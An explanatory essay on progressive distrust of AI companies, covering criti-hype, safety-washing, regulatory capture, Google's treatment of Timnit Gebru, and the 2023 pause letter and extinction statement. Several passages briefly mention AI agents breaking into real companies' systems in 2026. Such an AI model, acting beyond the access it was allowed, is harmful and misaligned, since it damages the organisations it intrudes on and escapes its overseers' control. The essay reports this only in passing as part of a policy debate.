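# Progressive distrust of AI companies and the charge that extinction warnings serve them

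## What progressive critics of AI companies claim

Many AI ethics researchers and left-wing campaigners believe that nobody should trust the companies building artificial intelligence (AI) to govern themselves. They also believe that warnings of human extinction from AI, some of them from the heads of those companies, exaggerate what the technology can do and so help to sell it. These critics usually want strict regulation, but many oppose regulation that focuses mainly on extinction or the loss of human control over AI. They would start with present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour, unsafe products and the local effects of data centres. Extinction risk here means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

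The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that began at New York University in 2017, is probably the most active institution promoting this view. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, a year after Google dismissed her, also promotes it. Before publishing their popular book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in a *Scientific American* essay that corporate labs use "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Left-wing magazines such as *Jacobin* publish versions of the argument and replies to it.

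Some on the left accept only part of this critique. The journalist Garrison Lovely and Senator Bernie Sanders also distrust the companies, but they take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Their disagreement with other critics became an open dispute in 2026, after AI agents broke into real companies' systems. The other critics also care about safety. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute described its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointing to existing risk assessment methods.

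### Criti-hype

Much of the argument relies on the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in a 2021 essay. The essay describes critics who take a start-up's promises at face value but present them as dangers. Its central passage, which Belshaw quotes at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, applies the term to criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism accepts and spreads a technology's exaggerated claims while condemning the technology.

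Two of Vinsel's original targets were Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), on how technology companies collect data to predict and steer behaviour, and *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a documentary in which former industry insiders say social media is built to manipulate its users. Both are hostile to the companies, but Vinsel argues that they also accept the companies' claims about how well the manipulation works. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* likewise accuses Zuboff's work of repeating marketing claims uncritically.

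The writer Cory Doctorow argued in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* (2022) that critics can help technology companies by repeating their boasts, even in horror. He used advertising as an example. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium on the claim that machine learning lets them influence what people buy, but Doctorow thought the evidence for this was thin. When Facebook experimented on 61 million users to see whether it could raise turnout at a US election, it got about 280,000 extra people to vote, fewer than one in 200. In his view, Barack Obama was therefore endorsing the companies' sales pitch when he blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people.

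Writers on AI soon took up the word. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) complained that scholars and policymakers discuss the dangers of AI products as though the products worked, when many do not. It called the fear of an AI too intelligent for humans to control "extremely premature", since a machine has to work before it can become that capable. In April 2023 Tristan Harris, the leading figure of *The Social Dilemma*, shared a video about AI called *The AI Dilemma*. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* accused the video's creators of reusing old scare tactics on a different technology. UMBAU's essay applied Vinsel's word to the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful models.

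Vinsel's essay uses "criti-hype" to describe careless outside critics who turn companies' rosy claims into dark ones. In the AI debate, some of the dark claims come from the companies themselves, so the word has become an accusation against them. A Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's idea makes this accusation in its title, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

The older meaning is still relevant, and it is awkward for progressives. Neil Selwyn, an education researcher, recounts in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* that Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024 and scolded progressive academics for chasing "barely existing" technologies while neglecting mundane causes of present suffering, such as bad housing or a lack of medicine. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gave a related warning to opponents of software that purports to read emotions or predict crime. Sharma advised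 them to argue first that such products cannot do what their makers promise, because calling the products frighteningly powerful concedes the sales pitch.

### Washing and capture

*Ethics washing* means using ethics boards, principles or research to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. Green (2021) argued in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that company ethics boards and published principles are weak because they cannot veto a project. One of Green's examples is the Partnership on AI, a coalition that Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. The human rights organisation Access Now resigned from it in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitude. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, offers a test of whether ethics serves the company's reputation or constrains what the company does.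 But Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, objected to critics who trivialise moral philosophy itself because companies have misused its vocabulary.

*Safety-washing* means presenting work or promises as safety when they do little to reduce harm or limit the company. A clear case would be a developer that praises safety at a summit but lobbies against the bill that would require it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests that the problem gets worse if people take "AI safety" to mean only future catastrophes, because developers can then talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Researchers who worry about extinction also accuse the same companies of safety-washing.

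*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of regulation by an industry to its own advantage. Doctorow's example is the painkiller OxyContin, whose makers claimed that it was not addictive while the US regulator failed to challenge them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that an industry has more money than the scattered public and a stronger interest in what the rules say. This imbalance grows where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all of those conditions. *Law Proofing the Future* uses the point to caution lawmakers against legislating in haste, whereas progressive critics conclude that the rules should be tougher and the industry should have less say in writing them. *Brainrot* (2026) defines capture more broadly, as regulators serving any special interest group over the public, and notes that think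 tanks and campaign groups also lobby over AI. Under that definition, an organisation that campaigns about extinction could capture a regulator just as a company could.

### The AI ethics and AI safety communities

A division between researchers underlies the quarrel about companies. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community focus mainly on justice, accountability and present harms, while the AI safety community focuses mainly on keeping very capable AI under control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats preventing existential catastrophe as a moral priority. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science.

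If a hiring program keeps rejecting qualified women, a safety researcher is likely to ask whether its designers gave it the wrong objective and how to specify a better one. An ethics researcher is likely to ask whose past decisions the program learned from, who chose to automate hiring, and who must answer for the result. Ethics researchers complain that safety research postpones justice for the sake of speculative dangers, while safety researchers complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

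AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reported that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields may be less separate than this suggests, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted some 3,500 papers by how they treat the other field and classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Most of these papers probably just don't mention the other field, which is enough to put them in that category. Only 32 papers were classed as "radical confrontation", meaning that they tried to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were more likely to do this. The research literature therefore shows little of the hostility seen in public.

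"AI safety" is also a misleading label for worry about extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black communities among the people AI harms, as an ethics researcher would expect. But only 28, or 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk. The rest mostly study how models behave, such as how users trick them into producing forbidden output.

### Five separate claims

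The progressive case against the companies contains at least five claims:

- Conduct: self-governance, meaning rules that companies write, apply and can change themselves, does not bind them.
- Interest: talk of extinction benefits the companies.
- Distraction: that talk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms.
- Capture: it yields rules that suit the incumbents, the companies already in the lead.
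- Capability: AI systems are too weak for the danger to be real.

Critics often make several of these claims together, and readers can easily mistake proof of one for proof of the others. A firm that sells flood barriers can profit from flood warnings whether or not they are accurate. Similarly, extinction warnings could be true even if they enrich AI companies, and they could be false without taking grants away from people who work on discrimination.

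People worried about extinction share the claim about companies' conduct more readily than the critics' other claims. Its early test cases come from Google, which set up and dissolved an external ethics board within days in 2019 and dismissed Gebru in 2020. Later cases include the voluntary safety promises that companies made to governments between 2023 and 2026, and companies' safety tests of their own models, which engineers can compare with the standards of older industries.

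AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) is the fullest statement of the claim that extinction warnings serve AI companies' interests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work. The institute argues that promising AGI is always just over the horizon keeps investment flowing, and that warnings of existential risk have much the same effect because they also portray the systems as all-powerful. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, adds a comparison with cigarette companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives answer it by pointing to a larger harm in the future. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they plotted it. This distinction matters because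 a benefit is much easier to show than a motive. Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. This is meant to show how new the AI strategy is, but it could equally suggest that calling your own product lethal is an odd way to sell it. The 2023 pause letter and the replies to it are the main test of the claim that the warnings serve the companies.

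The distraction claim assumes that people have a limited amount of concern, so that worrying about a hypothetical catastrophe leaves them less concerned about actual victims. Researchers can test this, at least for public attention, by showing people extinction warnings and measuring whether they care less about present harms afterwards. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a bolder version of the claim, calling the extinction thesis mainly an "ideological distraction" and citing Zuboff in support. Zuboff's book was one of Vinsel's examples of criti-hype.

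Progressive critics suspect that AI companies warn of a catastrophe, present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, and end up with rules that they can comply with but smaller rivals cannot. Whether this amounts to regulatory capture depends on what legislators write, so the natural evidence to examine is what the companies asked them for, from the European Union's AI Act to the bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted in 2026.

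The last claim, about capability, is the one most likely to become outdated. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Raji and colleagues called it uncontroversial that loss of control was a long way off. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents put that claim to a much harder test. This matters because criti-hype by definition involves exaggeration. If the systems really are becoming dangerous in the way the warnings describe, the warnings are not criti-hype, even if someone profits from them.

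The conduct and capability claims together help to explain why the left has two programmes for AI. Someone who accepts both sees unreliable companies selling faulty products, and will want regulation of the harm those products do now. Someone who accepts the conduct claim but rejects the capability claim sees unconstrained companies controlling very powerful systems. For that person, distrust of the companies is a reason to fear extinction more, and perhaps to call for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

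## Google's ethics board and the dismissal of Timnit Gebru

Much of the AI ethics community's distrust of self-governance comes from events at Google between 2019 and 2021. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with machine learning. Google said it would not renew the contract and published seven AI principles, which ruled out work on weapons but allowed other military work. It then tried to hold itself to such principles by asking outsiders for advice and by employing its own critics.

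### The external council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) announced a council of eight outsiders, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former US diplomat William Burns. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. The topics would have included military work and authoritarian states' use of AI, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

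Google employees objected to one member of the council, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter, they described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not work "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

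This is weaker evidence of ethics washing than it looks, because the protest ended the council before it could give Google any advice to ignore. The council's design is a better ground for complaint. Google chose the members and could disband them with a blog post, and nothing in Walker's announcement let them block a project or obliged Google to answer them. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes a passage from Piper's report that proposed a modest improvement, in which the board would make specific recommendations in public and Google would say whether it had followed them and why.

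### The dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Google's in-house critics achieved more than its council did. Timnit Gebru joined the company in September 2018. She and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already shown that commercial programs for guessing gender from photographs were nearly perfect on white men but often wrong about Black women. At Google, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team of about a dozen people. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) credits the team with getting Gmail to stop suggesting "he" in replies about engineers. The team also helped persuade Google to offer face recognition only for public figures, and only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold much broader services.

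In September 2020 Gebru and Emily Bender began writing a paper surveying the risks of large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict words. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval a day later, Vice reported. In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru's manager was allowed to read her a document listing objections to the paper, but not to send it to her. By her account, it described the paper as too bleak about the technology.

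Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for later research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. She also wrote to an internal email list for women, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nobody was accountable for the results. On 2 December Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately, citing her email to the list.

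Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's email to the list alongside one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean said Gebru had resigned. He also said the authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline instead of the two weeks Google requires, and that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said Google had fired her. She wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the draft for comment, and that the public relations and policy staff had known about the project before she started writing.

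Some of Dean's case looks weak. An employee group disputed the two-week rule using data on past internal reviews. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft, some of them to the kind of work Dean said it had left out. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. Authors also normally add missing citations in revision, and the conference accepted the paper.

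Gebru had offered to leave later, on conditions, and Google made her departure immediate, so whether she resigned is partly a matter of wording. More importantly, both sides agree that, as Fortune (2020) reported, Google asked her to withdraw the paper before she left. Its reasons are less clear, and Simonite could not establish who made the decision. One employee told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, while others suspected a turf war with Google's other responsible-AI teams. Gebru had also been fighting managers over the treatment of women and Black staff, and at least one colleague thought her behaviour far outside the norm. It would therefore be too simple to say that Google dismissed her for what the paper said.

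Other researchers' papers provide better evidence that Google interfered with findings, because those cases can't be put down to a clash of personalities. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed that the company had that year introduced a review for "sensitive topics", which sent researchers to its legal, policy and public relations teams. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The topics included bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a longer version of the same story. The manager who asked for a positive tone also said that authors need not "hide from the real challenges". But after Gebru left, the researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that company lawyers had played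 down the problems in another language model paper and removed its references to Google's technology.

Google fired Mitchell next, on 19 February 2021, for breaking its code of conduct and security policies. She had run a script to collect notes from her work email on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January Google had locked her account, telling Fortune (2021) that someone had used it to copy thousands of files and share them with outside accounts. Her lawyers said the firing followed her "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google", which is compatible with Google's explanation. Mitchell had earlier urged executives to let the paper appear, arguing that publishing it would help Google make the case that it could police itself.

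### What the paper said about language models

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) presented no new experiments. The published version has four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In slides with the same title, Bender (2022) names Mitchell and three more Google researchers as collaborators.

Their first concern was energy. They cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. An ordinary training run for BERT used roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, who may lose their country to the sea, to suffer the environmental harm from English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones in their own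 language, Dhivehi.

The second concern was training data that nobody had examined. A huge dataset is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men. Filtering can make the skew worse. One widely used dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", including pages by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

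Their third warning was that people would mistake fluent text for understanding. They argued that a language model learns only the form of language and has no access to its meaning. They called it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance), "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words according to probability. Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may trust text that nobody is accountable for. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

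This account of what the models can do is now badly out of date. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding" was taking place, and that models did well on tests of understanding partly by exploiting accidental cues. That was a reasonable reading of the tests of 2020. Language models now write working software and prove theorems that no human had proved, and accidental cues can't explain a correct proof of something new. Developers also train them on more than text, adding images and sound and rewarding them for working code and correct answers. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language, yet these companies now release new ones every few months. They also suspected that the pursuit of size was leading researchers "down the garden path", but larger models turned out to be a large part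 of the progress. Philosophers can still argue about whether a model means anything by its words, but the word "parrot" is misleading if it is taken to mean that the systems are weak.

The paper's other warnings have held up better. Models have become more efficient, as Dean said, but companies run so many of them that their electricity use is a bigger public issue than it was in 2021. Developers still train models on more text than anyone could read, and users confide in chatbots as if they were talking to a person. The complaint about Google's conduct doesn't depend on whether the paper was right, because a company that stops its researchers from publishing mistaken criticism can stop correct criticism in the same way.

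### Who pays for AI ethics research

Critics argued that the case showed a problem with corporate research itself more than with Google's managers. A company that employs its critics can steer what they study, read their drafts before anyone else does, and dismiss them, though it doesn't need to dismiss many. Mitchell chose smile detection for her first Google paper partly because smiles have pleasant associations, and she still sat through rounds of meetings with lawyers. Outsiders see only the research that gets through and can't tell what is missing. Simonite points out that independent experts are suspicious of pollution research by mining and chemical companies for this reason, whereas corporate researchers were central to AI ethics. Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had encouraged early in her career, concluded that "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

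Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that technology companies fund university researchers much as tobacco companies once did. Tobacco companies paid for research to make themselves look responsible, gain influence over universities, steer scientists' questions and find friendly experts. Their lawyers refused to fund proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, but paid for work on whether pet birds cause lung cancer.

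Abdalla and Abdalla checked the published CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for financial ties to large technology companies. Of the 49 who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, they could determine the direct funding of 33. Nineteen of those 33 (58%) had received grants or awards from the companies. If doctoral funding and past jobs, including internships, also count as ties, the number rises to 32 (97%).

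The 97% figure, the one people remember, leaves out 16 researchers whose funding is unknown. If none of them had ties to the companies, it would fall to 65%, and the share of ethics researchers who had received company money directly would fall from 58% to 39%. Direct funding was about as common among other computer science professors. Of those with known funding, 52% of all professors and 58% of those working on AI had received it, so there is little here to suggest that companies were singling out their critics. The findings do suggest that few people at these four elite universities could study the companies without a conflict of interest. The study did not test whether funded researchers reached kinder conclusions, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intend to influence researchers. Proof of the tobacco industry's motives came from documents that litigation exposed.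 They do point out that Google itself has treated funding as a reason to discount criticism, when it dismissed a campaign group's complaints because the software company Oracle funded the group.

In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen goes further and describes a "virtue economy" in which companies buy ethics and university laboratories supply it. Bietti had already warned that such criticism can turn into "ethics bashing", in a paper first drafted in December 2019, eight months after Google's council collapsed. Ethics bashing treats moral philosophy as only a cover for bad behaviour, sets it against political organising, or dismisses it as ivory-tower talk. Bietti sees ethics as a way of inquiring into which policies are better, and argues that it need not favour self-regulation. A recent example of what she objects to is Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*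 (2026), which calls the history of professional philosophy largely a history of "sell-outs".

The Google case helps to show why Bietti is right about this. "Stochastic Parrots" was ethics research that a technology company had largely paid for. Anyone who rejects such work because of its funding would have to reject the paper too. Critics also need some moral argument to explain what was wrong with suppressing it.

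### How far one company's conduct generalises

Google had published principles and hired a respected team, but executives still overrode that team when they chose to. This shows that such arrangements don't bind a company by themselves, though not how often companies override them. When Gebru worked at Microsoft, her study with Buolamwini found faults in several products, including Microsoft's own. A product manager questioned her about it, and the research lab then promoted the press coverage on its homepage. Microsoft kept its researchers at some distance from the business, which may matter more than either company's stated values.

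Google's conduct in 2020 is also limited evidence of how it behaves now. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes methods for managing AI risks that follow a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the report is Google's own account, so outsiders can't tell from it whether an in-house critic would be treated better today.

The case is least relevant to extinction, because Gebru had written years earlier that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" and the paper was about present harms. Some critics may see a pattern in which companies suppress warnings that make their products look faulty and welcome ones that make them look powerful. Google's behaviour fits that pattern, but it fits equally well with managers disliking any criticism related to search and advertising. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing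 Gebru's treatment with that of employees who warned their companies about extinction.

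## The 2023 pause letter and the reply that extinction talk is hype

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most ambitious work. To support its warning, the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper published two years earlier about very different dangers. The paper's authors replied within days that the letter was hype. Two months later, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about human extinction, which was easier for the critics to attack.

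### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. The letter said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause and that governments should impose one if the companies would not agree. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. By early May it had 27,565 signatures.

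The word "extinction" does not appear in the pause letter. The signatories asked whether we should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and whether we should risk losing control of civilisation, but also asked about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs. They wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. The signatories included the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Elon Musk. Tristan Harris also signed, as did Jeff Orlowski-Yang, who directed *The Social Dilemma*, a film that was one of Vinsel's original examples of criti-hype.

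Vinsel's description fits one part of the letter very well, because the campaigners accepted the companies' claims about how capable the product was and then called it dangerous. The letter said AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper from Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Musk's involvement made people suspicious for a different reason. His foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. He had left OpenAI on bad terms in 2018, and later in 2023 he launched a rival, xAI. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and called it "quite hilarious" that anyone thought the aim was to slow down Musk's competitors. Musk's interest is real, but it can't explain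 why Bengio signed. Bengio's stated reasons, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, include giving laws time to catch up. He also calls for public money for AI in health and climate research, which private companies often neglect.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a statement through DAIR. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and noted that they had made some of them in 2021, including ways to tell synthetic media from real media. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their objection that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" fools people into seeing a sentient being behind the text and distracts from companies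 that exploit people and accumulate power.

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, it also attacks the philosophy of the Future of Life Institute, calling the institute longtermist and linking it with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

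Other critics said more about who would gain from the letter. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that it would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Mitchell thought it would benefit the institute's supporters. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that ignoring "active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, a practical defect in a document asking for a verifiable pause.

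Tegmark defended the citation of "Stochastic Parrots" by saying that to cite someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". This defence fails by its own standard, because the sentence was about the profound risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and "Stochastic Parrots" had argued that language models understand nothing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the letter cited, also objected. Her work treats AI as a possible contributor to human extinction through its influence on decisions about things like climate change and nuclear war. She said AI does not need human-level intelligence for that. A person can therefore take the risk of extinction seriously without expecting superintelligence.

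The two sides were closer on policy than they seemed. Independent audits and liability for harm would help both workers whom automated systems treat unfairly and people worried about losing control of AI. The critics were right that the letter's language made the machines sound like the main actors. But they gave too little weight to its accusation that the companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control.

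### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

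People outside the industry also signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Of the 50 signatories displayed on the center's page, 20 gave an AI developer as their employer. The other 30 include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and a former UN disarmament chief, Angela Kane. Atoosa Kasirzadeh also signed, and later co-wrote the study of how seldom AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed and said it was crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

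The statement did not mention that harm. The columnist in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) was sceptical about extinction and more worried that AI would damage society as social media had. Bender again asked people to look at what corporations were doing in the name of AI.

The March letter called for a pause by the leading labs, and neither Altman, Hassabis nor Amodei is among the prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute lists. The May statement made no specific request, and all three signed it. Critics can fairly conclude that company heads will endorse warnings about the danger when doing so commits them to nothing, which is good evidence of safety-washing. It is not much evidence about whether alarm is profitable, though, because the pause was reason enough for them to avoid the March letter.

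### How a warning could work as advertising

The full criti-hype argument against the companies has four steps:

1. A system that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful.
2. Investors, customers and governments want powerful technology, so they give its makers money.
3. Everyone else defers to the makers, who seem to be the only people able to control it.
4. The makers therefore gain from the warning, whatever they meant by it.

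The AI Now Institute's 2025 chapter on AGI calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because almost any harm looks acceptable next to a machine that will solve everything. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate because he thought people would fail to solve climate change by themselves and AGI had the best chance of doing it. The chapter says the promise of AGI attracts money for chips and data centres, which favours the few companies that already have the most computing power. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that AGI would have arrived when AI could make $100 billion in profits. The chapter also counts nurses and parents among the losers, because their knowledge of hospitals and schools matters less once engineers become the experts on everything.

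The institute thinks that extinction warnings produce a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress something makes it better known. In its view, people who campaign against a terrifying AI make others notice and adopt it, which strengthens the industry. The warnings also encourage the idea of an arms race, since a government that believes AI is so dangerous will want to keep it from China.

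Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* makes a similar argument more mockingly. They treat the "doomers", who expect AI to destroy us, and the "boosters", who expect it to save us, as fundamentally alike, because both assume that companies are building something like a mind. Bender and Hanna regard "AI" itself as a marketing term for a jumble of technologies, and recommend ridicule as a way to resist it.

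Most of the AI Now Institute's examples concern the promise of AGI. It discusses the warnings in one short passage, which gives no figures showing that the warnings increased adoption or investment. Its strongest example is the arms race, because the US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. But those restrictions also cost American chip makers sales.

The second step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because people pay for power that they expect to control. Warnings about asbestos don't make people buy more of it. An extinction warning helps sales only if buyers believe that AI will be powerful and ignore the warning that it may be uncontrollable. Some people with money in AI clearly thought the warnings were bad for business, since they would have had little reason to object to free advertising. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing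 AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder", as *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Andrew Ng, who ran an AI start-up, called the six-month pause "a terrible idea".

Fear has also attracted money from people who share it. In a conversation transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Such investors believe the warning, conclude that somebody will build the dangerous machine anyway, and fund a company that they hope will be more careful. *Whose Safety?* likewise argues that the fear of apocalypse has spurred people to try to build AGI first. This link between extinction warnings and investment seems more plausible than the Streisand effect, and it doesn't require anyone to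 be cynical.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes how companies present building AGI as an ethical duty in the face of alleged existential risks. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) adds that if AGI looks like the next stage of human history, the choices of a few firms and their investors look like something nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose. The May statement is compatible with this kind of deference to companies because it left open who should reduce the risk, but the March letter is not, because it called for governments to step in if the companies refused to pause.

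### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made a historical argument about the same people in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*. They argued that so many organisations were trying to build AGI because of a group of overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL.

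Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the early 1990s. Singularitarianism looks forward to an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds us. Modern cosmism looks forward to spreading through space and re-engineering the universe. Yudkowsky founded rationalism, a community that tries to reason better. The last two on the list are effective altruism and longtermism.

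Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the eugenics of Francis Galton and his successors, who wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres explains that some twentieth-century eugenicists asked why humanity should stop at perfecting itself when it could create a superior species. This idea became transhumanism, which later attached itself to genetic engineering and AI. Gebru found the link to AGI surprisingly direct. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI" with a book in 2007, also wrote a cosmist manifesto and hoped to create superhuman beings.

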